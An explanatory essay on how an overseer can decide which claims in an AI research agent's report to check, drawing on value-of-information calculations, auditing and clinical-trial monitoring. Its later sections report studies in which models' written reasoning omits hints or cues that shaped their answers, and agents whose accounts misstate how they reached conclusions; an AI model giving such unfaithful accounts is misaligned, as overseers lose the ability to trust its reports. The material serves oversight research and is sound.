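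The instruction to keep everything else the same is misleading when two claims rest on one source. Suppose the district learned both B and D from one letter from the power company. If the overseer treats B as false and keeps D, the conclusion still holds. But if B is false, the most likely reason is that the letter is unreliable, which puts D in doubt too.

In the extreme case, there is a 0.8 chance that the letter is right about both and a 0.2 chance that it is wrong about both. The conclusion's probability is then 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 instead of 0.893, so the chance that it is wrong more than doubles, from 10.7% to 24%. Including the letter in the graph and applying the removal test to it solves this problem. The letter's importance is 0.95, the same as that of B and D together. The same applies to several news articles that repeat one press release.

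Many conclusions are also matters of degree. If an electric bus saves $4,000 a year in fuel instead of $6,000, the district's total gain falls from $1.6 million to $640,000. Electric buses are still cheaper than diesel, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the fuel figure, but a budget that counts on $1.6 million does. It helps to write down the exact decision before testing any claims.

How much a conclusion depends on a claim also varies with how confidently the conclusion is stated. Yu and Zenker cite James Freeman's example that "certainly guilty" and "possibly guilty" express different commitments to the same proposition. If B is false, the probability that the district will have electric buses running in September is 0.665, so the district can still say that it will *probably* have them, but no longer that it is nearly certain to.

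### How reliable are graphs drawn by language models?

A language model can draw a graph of a long report much faster than a person, but researchers know more about whether such graphs are well formed than about whether they are right. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, started with 112 short texts that people had already drawn argument graphs for. They damaged copies of the graphs in four ways, for example by adding a link to a claim that didn't exist or making two claims support each other in a circle, then asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review every graph three times.

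The model found at least 96% of each kind of fault in at least one of the three reviews. But it objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of the 112 changed between identical requests. These graphs had three to ten claims, so the results may not hold for a forty-page report. An ordinary program found all the inserted faults with no false alarms.

Neither result shows whether a graph represents the argument correctly. A model could draw a well-formed graph that wrongly shows B and D as both necessary, and the overseer would then overestimate how much the conclusion depends on each. Bąba and Chudziak point out that no software can check exactly whether the links match the text, because that takes judgment.

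In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a program that traces faulty sentences in AI research reports back through the notes of the agents that produced them. In one system, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the main agent, which assembles the report, rather than the agents that searched the web. In a test on 50 sentences, the program's error type matched the human annotators' 76% of the time, and its choice of supporting passages matched theirs on 75% of the relevant sentences.

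That accuracy is less useful for a chain of links than for a single link. If each link had a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others, a chain of three would be right only 42% of the time. But Deng and colleagues found that their program located fewer decisive errors without its graph of how errors spread, so a graph drawn by a model can be useful even if parts of it are wrong.

An overseer who uses such a graph should compare the links nearest the conclusion with the text of the report before checking any facts. These links are usually few, and a mistake in one can make a whole branch of claims look more or less important than it is.

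## How should limited checking time be divided among claims?

Checking a claim can improve a decision only if some possible result would change what the overseer does. If the school district has already signed a contract for electric buses, learning that the grant will be late can't help it decide whether to buy them, however much the conclusion depended on the grant. The value of checking a claim is the expected improvement in the decision from learning whether it is true.

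### The value of one check

The district concluded that it could run electric buses from September. For that to be true, the grant had to arrive on time (A, probability 0.95), and either the present power supply had to be strong enough (B, 0.8) or a new one had to be ready by September (D, 0.7).

Suppose the district gains 1 unit if it orders the buses and the conclusion is true. If it orders them and the conclusion is false, it loses 4, because it pays for buses it can't use. If it waits, it neither gains nor loses. If p is the probability that the conclusion is true, the expected gain from ordering is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is positive only if p is above 0.8. Before any checks, p is 0.893 and the expected gain is 0.465, so the district should order.

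Now suppose the district can find out for certain whether the grant will arrive in time. If it will, p rises to 0.94 and the expected gain from ordering rises to 0.7. If it won't, the district waits and gets 0. The grant has a 0.95 probability of arriving in time, so the expected gain with the check is 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, which is 0.200 more than without it.

There is a quicker way to get the same figure. Since the district would order anyway, only bad news can change its decision. The value of the check is therefore the chance that the claim is false, multiplied by the expected loss that the district then avoids:

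| Claim | Chance that it is false | Expected loss from ordering if it is false | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the grant arrives in time | 0.05 | 4 | 0.200 |
| B: the present supply is enough | 0.20 | 0.675 | 0.135 |
| D: the new supply is ready | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.060 |

This order is the reverse of ranking the claims by doubt. D is the claim most likely to be false, but the present supply would probably be enough even if it were. The probability of the conclusion would fall to 0.76, and ordering would be only a slightly bad idea. Without the grant, ordering would certainly lose 4.

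These figures assume that a check always gives the right answer. If a call to the state would reveal only 60% of the cases where the grant will be late, checking A is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 4 = 0.12. A quick look at a cited page often misses some errors too.

### Cost, order and when to stop

Checks also take different amounts of time. Suppose confirming the grant (A) takes four hours of calls and paperwork, testing the depot's supply (B) takes one hour, and asking the power company about its schedule (D) takes half an hour. Per hour, checking A is worth 0.050, B 0.135 and D 0.120. B therefore comes first, even though A is the most valuable to check when time is ignored.

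That ranking holds only until the first result, so an overseer who works down a fixed list would miss how the value of each remaining check changes. If B is true, the district can charge its buses whether or not D is true, so checking D is worth nothing. If B is false, p falls to 0.665 and the district should wait unless it gets better news. Checking D is then worth 0.525 instead of 0.060, because confirming D would raise p to 0.95 and make ordering worthwhile. Checking A is worth nothing for the moment, since even a guaranteed grant would raise p only to 0.7.

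Recalculating after each result helps, but it still covers only one check at a time. The district needs to know whether it can charge the buses, and it has its answer once it finds that either B or D is true. Starting with B takes an hour, plus half an hour for D in the one case in five where B is false, for an average of 1.1 hours. Starting with D takes half an hour, plus an hour for B in the three cases in ten where D is false, for an average of 0.8 hours. The answer is worth 0.24 in either order. An overseer with only an hour should check B, but one with an hour and a half should start with D.

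The overseer should stop checking when no remaining check is worth its cost. Suppose an hour of checking costs 0.06 units. Once the overseer knows that the district can charge the buses, checking A is worth 0.200 units but costs 0.24, so the district should order the buses without checking A. At 0.02 units an hour, the check would be worthwhile. The hourly cost hardly matters for large decisions. If a unit is $100,000 and an hour costs $60, all three checks are worth many times their cost, and only the deadline limits how much the overseer can check.

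An overseer who considers checks one at a time may also stop too early. Suppose a wrong order loses 1 unit instead of 4, so the district should order whenever p is above 0.5. Checking only B or only D could not change the decision, because p would still be 0.665 without B and 0.76 without D. Each check alone is therefore worth nothing, but checking both is worth 0.06, the chance that both claims are false. That is slightly more than the 0.05 from checking A.

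### When two claims rest on one source

If B and D both come from one letter from the power company, and that letter has a 0.8 chance of being right, the probability of the conclusion is 0.76. That is below the 0.8 the district needs, so it should no longer order without checking.

If the check confirms the letter, p rises to 0.95 and ordering has an expected gain of 0.75. Checking the letter is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, three times as much as the best single check when the claims were independent. The check is valuable this time because confirming the letter would lead the district to order.

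Checking the grant first would be worth nothing, because even if the grant were certain, p would be exactly 0.8, and ordering has no expected gain at that value. Once the overseer has confirmed the letter, checking the grant is worth 0.200.

### How accurate do the probabilities have to be?

An overseer can only estimate these probabilities. Measured error rates, such as one serious misquotation in about twelve scholarly citations, are only a starting point. To see how much the ranking depends on the estimates, the overseer can change one at a time. The table gives the value of each check per hour, with the claims independent again:

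| Estimate changed | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.120 |
| A is 0.90, not 0.95 | 0.100 | 0.170 | 0.240 |
| A is 0.99, not 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.024 |
| B is 0.70, not 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.203 | 0.405 |
| B is 0.90, not 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0 |

B ranks ahead of A in every row, so the overseer can safely leave the grant until later. Rough estimates are enough to support that decision, partly because checking A takes four times as long as checking B, and people can usually estimate hours better than probabilities. The choice between B and D is much less certain, because a change of 0.05 in the probability of A is enough to put D first, even though A has nothing to do with electricity.

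Wrongly assuming that claims are independent can do more damage than any of these changes. In every row of the table, the district should still order the buses without checking, but if both claims rest on one letter, it should wait. Asking where B and D came from is a better use of ten minutes than deciding whether D has a probability of 0.7 or 0.75.

### Why check some claims at random?

An overseer who checks only the most valuable claims learns little about the rest, because the checked claims aren't typical. They may contain more errors than the others or, if the author took special care over them, fewer. To estimate how many errors remain, the overseer has to check a random sample of the other claims. Random sampling also prevents an author from predicting which claims will go unchecked.

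Suppose the overseer checks 30 claims drawn at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 10%, the chance of finding none would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. At an error rate of 9.5%, it would be 5%, so the overseer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 10%. Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. If n random claims contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

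Checking 30 claims and finding no errors is a lot of work for modest assurance, since up to 20 claims in a 200-claim report could still be wrong. Lowering the upper limit on the error rate from 10% to 5% takes 60 claims without an error, and lowering it to 1% takes 300. A single error among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

Random checks are a poor way to find one particular error. If a report has 100 claims and its conclusion depends on one that is false, a random sample of 30 has a 30% chance of including that claim. The overseer should therefore first check the claims that are most valuable to check, then use a random sample to learn about the rest.

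How much time to set aside for random checks depends partly on how often the overseer will use the same research agent. Checking five random claims in a single report tells the overseer very little. But an office that checks five from each weekly report will have checked 260 after a year. If it has found no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.2%, provided that neither the agent nor the kind of question has changed much. These checks could also show that an update has made the agent worse.

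### Auditing

Auditors have long had to check selectively because large companies have too many transactions to examine them all. They first decide how large an error would matter. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since renumbered, is a rule from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, that requires auditors to set materiality as a specific dollar amount when planning an audit. The equivalent in the bus report is the $80,000 threshold for the grant.

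Auditors also set a smaller limit, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts, because errors that are harmless separately can be material together. Suppose the grant for each electric bus is $15,000 smaller than reported, the bus costs $15,000 more, and the fuel saving is $1,000 a year less, or $12,000 over 12 years. Any one of these errors would still leave electric buses cheaper than diesel, but together they add up to $42,000 per bus, more than the $40,000 the district expected to save.

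Some small errors matter. PCAOB's *AS 2810 ARM Amendment* gives the example of a small illegal payment that could expose the company to a large loss, and adds that a small misstatement can be material if it was intentional. Similarly, a fabricated reference in an AI report can matter even if the conclusion doesn't depend on it.

#### Sampling by value

Auditors often choose which transactions to check using monetary-unit sampling, which ACCA's *Audit sampling* classes as a value-weighted selection. Each dollar, rather than each invoice, has an equal chance of selection. As HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* explains, a $1,000 invoice is therefore four times as likely to be sampled as a $250 one.

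Suppose a company's unpaid invoices total $1 million and an auditor wants a sample of 50. The auditor picks a random dollar among the first $20,000 and then every 20,000th dollar after it, and examines the invoices that contain those dollars. Any invoice of $20,000 or more is certain to be in the sample. If a sampled invoice for $5,000 should have been for $4,000, it is overstated by 20%. The selected dollar represents $20,000 of the total, so the auditor estimates that this $20,000 is overstated by $4,000.

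This method is attractive for AI reports too because it combines priority with chance. An overseer could draw claims at random but give a higher chance of selection to those the conclusion depends on more. However, the overseer would have to estimate that dependence, whereas an invoice's amount is printed on it. The importance of claims also can't be added up like invoice amounts, since the Birnbaum importance of B and D together is twice the sum of their separate values.

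Monetary-unit sampling cannot select a transaction that the company never recorded, because that transaction has no dollars in the books. According to AccountingTools' *Monetary unit sampling definition*, auditors use separate tests for omitted transactions and for accounts with zero or negative balances. A sample of claims, however well chosen, would likewise never include the missing cost of the chargers.

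#### What auditors do with the errors they find

An overseer could adopt several rules from IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022) almost unchanged. One is that if an auditor can't examine a selected item, for instance because the documents are lost, and no other test is suitable, the auditor must count it as an error. An overseer who instead replaces claims whose sources are paywalled will underestimate the error rate if agents misstate those sources more often than open ones.

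The auditor must also assume that an error in the sample represents others outside it. The auditor can treat it as a one-off only if additional tests show this with a high degree of certainty, and IAASA expects such cases to be extremely rare. If several errors have something in common, such as a location or period, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. In an AI report, the wrong numbers might all have come from tables in PDF files.

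Auditors can reduce their work by splitting the accounts into groups. If a fifth of the items contain 90% of the value, for example, the auditor can examine those more heavily and reach a separate conclusion about the rest. But if auditors expect many errors, the standard suggests a large sample or an examination of every item. That makes it harder to check AI reports the way auditors check accounts, because in Onweller and colleagues' test of research agents, the cited pages supported at most 77% of the claims. Even if that estimate is too low, few auditors would rely on a small sample of accounts with so many errors.

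### Clinical trials

Researchers who run clinical trials have tested selective checking. Hospitals in a trial copy information from patients' medical records into the trial's forms. In source data verification, a monitor visits the hospital and compares the forms with the records. Drug companies have traditionally done this for most of the data, and on-site monitoring can account for up to a quarter of a trial's cost.

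*Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials* (Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues, 2014) analysed 1,168 trials from 53 sponsors. Only 3.7% of the data changed for any reason after the hospitals first entered them. In the median trial, source data verification led to corrections in 1.1% of the data. Sheetz and colleagues conclude that verifying everything has a negligible effect on data quality.

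The authors worked for drug companies, which would save money by verifying less, and for Medidata, which sells trial software. A bigger problem is that the study counted corrections rather than errors, so it treated any mistake the monitors overlooked as a correct entry. It also couldn't separate critical from trivial data, so the 1.1% doesn't measure how many corrections mattered.

Visits may have been more useful for finding omissions. Hospitals recorded 7.5% to 11.8% of adverse events (harm to patients during the trial), and 1.7% to 3.6% of serious ones, within one to seven days after a monitor had checked the relevant patient visit. Some of these late entries may have had other causes, such as slow laboratory results. Even so, a monitor who reads the medical records, rather than only comparing existing entries with them, can discover events that nobody entered.

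Complete verification can be expensive. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification* (Abbasi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of COVID-19 treatments that ran without such checks. One of its funders demanded them afterwards, and monitors then verified the data of 333 of the 1,111 patients. They changed 1,234 of 340,532 entries (0.36%) and added two adverse events, but none of the trial's conclusions changed. The work took 61,073 hours and cost $6.1 million, or about $5,000 for each changed entry.

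Abbasi and colleagues designed the trial to record data accurately from the start, with a short daily checklist and automatic transfer of some records, so a less careful trial might have had more errors. Important data aren't always more accurate than supporting data. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports errors in 0.47% of key data points and 0.18% of supporting ones, and 30 of the 36 errors in the key data concerned the reporting of serious adverse events.

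#### Trials of selective monitoring

The strongest evidence comes from ADAMON, a study that randomly assigned hospitals to full or selective monitoring. It included 213 hospitals and clinics from 11 academic trials (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*). Under full monitoring, monitors verified all the data for every patient. Under selective monitoring, they visited less often and concentrated on each trial's main risks.

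For trials of intermediate risk, selective monitors confirmed that every patient existed and had given consent. They checked other key data for at least 20% of patients, or at least 50% at sites with noticeable problems. They also verified all the data for one patient in each site's random sample, to catch any systematic errors by staff in data they would otherwise ignore. An overseer could similarly check the claims that a report's conclusion depends on, plus every claim on one randomly chosen page.

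Auditors who didn't know which kind of monitoring each site had received then examined 1,618 patients' files and found no marked difference. Full monitoring took 2.7 times as much time on site, and Brosteanu and colleagues calculate that it could have lowered the share of patients with a major problem by at most about eight percentage points.

But 996 of the 1,618 patients (62%) had at least one major problem that neither kind of monitoring had prevented or fixed. In some trials the share was as high as 99%. ADAMON therefore shows only that selective monitoring was about as good as full monitoring. It also excluded high-risk trials, and some of its authors had invented the selective method. Many of the problems came from needlessly complicated trial rules, which checking can't fix.

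In the TEMPER study, Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested whether warning signs can identify the hospitals most in need of a monitoring visit (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, 2018). The signs included late forms, a lot of missing data and an unusual number of serious adverse events. In three large cancer trials, the researchers paired 42 hospitals that had several warning signs with 42 similar hospitals that had few, and sent monitors to both.

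The monitors found at least one new major or critical problem at 88.1% of the hospitals with warning signs and 81.0% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But many of the problems concerned patients who should have signed a new consent form after minor changes to the list of side effects. When Stenning and colleagues left these out, the shares were 85.7% and 59.5%, a clear difference. The warning signs were therefore somewhat useful for predicting the problems that mattered more, though of little use for predicting problems in general. The monitors also checked more consent forms at the hospitals with warning signs, which may explain part of the gap.

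Expert judgments of risk can be misleading too. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* applied ADAMON's method to 43 studies and found that those rated high-risk had fewer problems, probably because people had planned them more carefully. Similarly, a research agent could make fewer errors on questions that look important if it takes more care over them. An overseer should then lower their estimate of how likely the agent's claims on those questions are to be wrong, but not their estimate of how much the conclusion depends on them.

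Cochrane's 2021 systematic review, *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, found only eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. In the two that compared selective with full monitoring, the risk of a major problem was nearly the same (risk ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane had moderate confidence in this result and low or very low confidence in most of the others.

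One of the eight studies tested adding annual visits to central checks of the data. Monitors found major or critical problems in 6.4% of patients with the visits and 3.8% without them. The visits cost an extra $2 million, and none of the problems missed without them seriously affected patients' safety or the trial's results. Judging the value of checking requires this kind of comparison, which includes whether the additional findings would have changed anything.

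*Source data verification (SDV) quality in clinical research*, a review, found no absolute measure of how accurately monitors catch errors when they verify data. Without that figure, nobody can be sure how much a trial loses by verifying less. This objection is more basic, but it applies equally to full verification, since a low correction rate could mean either that the data are good or that the monitors miss most of the errors.

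#### The current guideline

Regulators now recommend selective monitoring. The current international standard is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), whose main part took effect in the EU in July 2025. According to Galio's *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration released its final version that September.

Under the guideline, companies should judge each risk by its likelihood, its impact and how easily someone would detect the harm. Monitors can check a sample of the data, but they should verify the data that the trial's plan identifies as most critical. If earlier results suggest a problem, they should change the sample size and the kinds of data they check. Companies should also set acceptable limits in advance where relevant, and look for a systematic cause when the trial exceeds them.

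Besides dependence, error probability and cost, it is useful to consider detectability, because an error that will come to light in time anyway is less urgent to check for. If the price of an electric bus is wrong, the district will find out when it asks manufacturers for bids, before it has spent anything. But it will learn that the buses wear out after seven years instead of 12 only after paying for them.

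Trial monitors have two advantages over someone checking an AI report. They can usually compare an entry with the original medical record, whereas the page an AI report cites may itself be wrong. They also visit while the trial is still running, so when they find an error in one patient's data, the staff can avoid repeating it with the next patient. Checking a finished report improves only that report, unless someone uses the result to change the agent's instructions.

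### Choosing studies to replicate

Scientists who repeat earlier studies to see whether the results hold up face a choice much like an overseer's. A Dutch research funder set aside €3 million for replications in 2016 and could fund only about a tenth of the proposals in each of the first three years. Isager, van Aert and colleagues (2021), in *Deciding What to Replicate*, propose choosing studies by their replication value:

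replication value = value of knowing whether the claim is true × present uncertainty about it

Uncertainty runs from 0, when scientists are sure that the claim is true or sure that it is false, to 1, when they consider both equally likely. In the model, existing knowledge is worth the value of the claim multiplied by (1 − uncertainty). A replication that removed all doubt would raise this to the full value, and the increase is the replication value. Repeating a famous result that psychology students reproduce every year has almost no replication value, because nobody doubts it. Replicating a doubtful claim that nobody needs to know about has no replication value either.

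Isager and colleagues point out that this formula is essentially what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information. It overestimates the gain from a study because no real study removes all doubt. It can still rank studies in roughly the right order, as long as replications of high-value claims don't remove systematically more or less of the doubt than others. Teams consider cost after ranking the studies. If three studies have the same replication value and a team can afford to replicate either the first or both of the others, it should replicate the other two.

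Isager and colleagues suggest converting a probability P into a measure of uncertainty with the formula 1 − 2|0.5 − P|. (They describe the two ends of this scale the wrong way round, but the formula is right.) For the district's claims, this gives an uncertainty of 0.1 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.6 for D. Multiplying these by the claims' Birnbaum importance would put A last at 0.094, behind B and D at 0.114 each, although checking A is worth the most to the district.

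The two rankings differ because the formula leaves out what anyone will do with the answer. In the district's case, even a small chance that A is false deserves attention because ordering without the grant is sure to lose 4 units. Leaving out the use of the answer is reasonable for replication, since a scientific finding may affect thousands of decisions that nobody can list in advance. Isager and colleagues mention that a fuller model could include the harm from being wrong. An overseer usually has only one decision to make and can use it to calculate the value of each check.

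Isager and colleagues quote researchers who think that scientists should choose replications as they choose other projects, according to their interests and skills, rather than by a formula. Isager and colleagues reply that a stated rule at least lets others see why a study was worth repeating and argue about it. Similarly, an overseer who writes down why some claims went unchecked lets the people who rely on the report see and question those reasons.

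A claim's value is hard to measure. Many proposals use the number of citations, and one suggests that any study with 100 citations should have had a replication attempt. But FORRT's *Choosing the Target Study*, a guide for replication researchers, warns that other scientists may cite a study as a bad example. How often an AI report repeats a claim would be just as unreliable a guide. For example, the report on the school buses gives the grant amount only once.

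## Can a model point out its own most important and most doubtful claims?

An overseer could avoid much of this estimating by asking the agent that wrote the report which claims to check first. To answer well, the agent has to say which claims its conclusion depends on and which claims may be wrong, and it can be able to do one but not the other. If the agent in the school bus example took the grant figure from a search snippet, it might correctly say that its recommendation depends on the grant but fail to mention that it never opened the state's web page.

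The agent's own assessment is more useful for finding doubtful claims than important ones. Anyone who has the report can check how much the grant matters by redoing the calculation without it, so the agent has no obvious advantage over another careful reader. But a reader can learn that the agent guessed a figure or skipped a page only from the agent or its log.

### What careful human authors disclose

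Some human analysts already label their claims this way. *Reasoning Transparency* (Muehlhauser, 2017), a guide for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, advises authors to say which considerations matter most to their conclusions, how confident they are in each major claim, and what kind of support they have for it. The support might be a careful reading of studies they are qualified to judge, a skim of studies they aren't qualified to judge, or a vague impression from conversations.

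The labels can be very short. In a report on insomnia, Muehlhauser introduced a claim about a sleep-measuring device with "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", so a reader knows the claim needs checking if anything depends on it. Muehlhauser also made clear that the report's conclusions came almost entirely from randomised trials, so a reader would know to start with those.

Muehlhauser offers the advice from experience and doesn't test whether it helps readers. Even someone who believes in the practice can forget it. Muehlhauser concedes that an earlier report, on carbohydrates and obesity, didn't make clear that randomised trials had played the largest role in its conclusions.

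A more systematic version is a table of claims with what would overturn each one. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) has such a table in an appendix. One row concerns the idea that the failures observed in the study are specific to pretrained language models. The authors mark it "Not claimed", because they haven't completed the comparison with other systems that it would need. An overseer could ask a research agent for the same thing. For the bus report, a useful answer would look like this:

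| Claim | What the agent did to support it | What would change the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Grant of $120,000 | Read a search snippet without opening the page | A grant below $80,000 |
| Fuel saving of $6,000 a year | Read one manufacturer's trial in full | A saving below about $2,700 |
| Diesel exhaust aggravates asthma | Relied on general knowledge | Nothing, because the recommendation is about cost |

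Any current model can fill in a table like this, but the entries may not be true. The middle and right-hand columns can be wrong for different reasons.

### Are the reasons a model gives the ones that moved its answer?

A model's explanation can leave out what determined its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models a series of solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others, where the model must have reached it in some other way.

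Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) examined the same question in models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers added hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That model is now several generations old, so the figure shouldn't be applied to current models, but the method is still useful. It involves changing the input, checking whether the answer changes, and comparing the result with what the model wrote.

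#### Measuring what each step contributes

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied this method to single sentences of a model's reasoning. They chose 10 hard mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and recorded one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. For every sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. When continuing from before the sentence, the model usually wrote something else in its place. They excluded replacements that meant much the same as the original, then compared the two sets of final answers. They rated a sentence as more important the more the two sets differed.

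Bogdan and colleagues found that the most influential sentences were those in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt and backtracked. Recalling a fact or doing a calculation mattered less. Calculations seemed to matter most when the researchers used a cruder measure, interrupting the model after each sentence and forcing it to answer at once. A calculation completes the answer, but an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable.

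One of the problems was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first pursued the answer 20, because the number has five digits and each can take up to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Suppose a model corrects itself after writing that it should try converting the number to decimal. That sentence is the reason it got the answer right, but a proof that the answer is 19 doesn't need it.

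What caused an answer can therefore differ from what logically supports it. A claim is load-bearing if the conclusion logically depends on it. If an agent chose electric buses after reading one enthusiastic article, and only then worked out the costs, its report misdescribes how it reached the conclusion. But if every figure in the calculation is right, the recommendation still holds, and the grant is still the claim to check first.

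The causes can still matter to an overseer, because an influence the agent doesn't mention may be an unstated premise, such as a hint in the user's question about which answer they would like.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it defines a reasoning step's importance as how much the step raises the chance of a particular outcome. If 40% of continuations from just before the step reach the outcome and 70% of those from just after it do, the step has an importance of 0.3. The outcome can be the correct answer or the model's original answer. A step that leads the model firmly into a mistake is therefore very important to the original answer but harmful when measured against the correct one. The paper compares this importance with how important a step looks to a judge, and argues that a readable chain of reasoning isn't necessarily a guide to what produced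 the answer.

#### Does the model know what mattered?

There is some evidence that a model's internal activity contains information about which of its reasoning steps are important. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict each step's importance from that activity. The probe identified more of the important steps than surface features such as a step's length, position or amount of arithmetic did. But a probe has direct access to the model's internal activity, and the model may be unable to put the same information into words.

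*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests whether models correctly name the information they relied on. A model receives a question with several pieces of outside information, each supporting a known answer. It writes its reasoning, its answer and a line naming what it relied on. The researchers then withhold one piece at a time and see whether the answer changes. They report that training on such comparisons makes models better at naming the information they used.

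The measure counts information that supports an answer as having no influence if the model would have given that answer anyway, which would be a problem in a research report. If two web pages both give the grant as $120,000, removing either one doesn't change the answer, so by this measure the model could correctly say it relied on neither. The overseer would still want to know about both pages and whether one copied the other.

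It is also hard to define a perfect self-report, because measures of actual importance don't agree closely. Bogdan and colleagues compared their resampling method with two others that use a model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text. The average correlations were 0.22 and 0.20, where 1 would mean that two methods gave the same ranking. They consider this substantial for methods that capture partly different things. However, the results for all three methods came from one small model and 20 attempts at mathematics problems, which are very different from a forty-page report.

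Resampling takes too much computation for routine use. The attempts averaged 144 sentences, so sampling 100 continuations per sentence would mean about 14,400 continuations for one answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes AttriCoT, a method that needs less computation. It estimates each part's importance from how changes to the reasoning affect the probability of the text that follows, and the number of model runs grows only in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets and four models, its rankings predicted the models' behaviour better than those of other methods did. An overseer with such a tool wouldn't need to rely on the model's own account of what influenced it.

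### Can a model tell when it doesn't know?

A model that can tell which of its claims are doubtful should decline to answer when it doesn't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which a model can answer or decline. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals.

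The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

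A rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong, since the questions it answered correctly aren't in the calculation. Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is its percentage of correct answers minus its percentage of wrong ones. Together with the hallucination rate, that implies about 65% correct and 17% wrong. The same calculation for the Gemini models gives these figures:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of the questions it answered |
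|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 21% |

Of the three models, Opus answers the most questions correctly, but an overseer who accepts all its answers will accept a wrong one about one time in five. Argon leaves far more questions unanswered, and when it does answer, that is better evidence that the answer is right.

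Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cut the rate from 92% to 51% in September. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra raised it again while scoring higher on the firm's general index, so a more capable model isn't automatically better at admitting ignorance. The test also covers only what models remember. An agent that can search the web has more information, but it must judge whether to trust the page it has found, which the test doesn't measure.

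Declining to answer is a yes-or-no decision. Ranking claims needs finer distinctions, so an overseer might ask the model for the probability that each claim is true. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, for example if 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true. For triage, the probabilities must also be lower for false claims than for true ones. Suppose 17% of the claims in a model's reports are false and the model gives every claim an 83% chance of being true. The model is perfectly calibrated, but the overseer can't use its probabilities to decide which claims to check first.

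### Filtering out doubtful claims

If a model's confidence scores partly separate false claims from true ones, an overseer can use them to delete doubtful claims and guarantee an error rate for what remains. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduces a method in which a program splits an answer into claims, scores each one and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold comes from earlier answers that people have checked in full.

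Suppose an office has checked every claim in 99 earlier reports. For each report, it notes the highest score given to a false claim, since a threshold just above that score would have removed all the report's false claims. It then sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just above the 90th.

When a new report arrives, its highest false score can fall in any of 100 places among the 99 sorted scores from the old reports. If the new report is of the same kind as the old ones, each place is equally likely. In 90 of the 100 places, the score is below the threshold and the filter removes every false claim. The office can therefore expect at least 90% of its filtered reports to contain no false claims. With n checked reports and an accepted failure rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list.

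A 90% chance that a report contains no errors is a strong guarantee. If the report makes 40 independent claims, each one has to be about 99.7% likely to be correct.

The method works even if the scores are poor, but the filter then deletes many claims. If the model gave its highest possible score to a false claim in ten or more of the 99 reports, the threshold has to be above every possible score, and the filter deletes every claim. Checking 99 reports in full is also the work that an overseer is trying to avoid, though an office that uses one agent for years could spread that work over many reports. The 90% is an average over all reports, so the filter may fail much more often on an unfamiliar subject. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent or the type of question changes.

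A filter that judges each claim separately can also remove premises that an argument needs. In the bus report, it might delete the claim about the grant as doubtful but keep the recommendation that depends on it.

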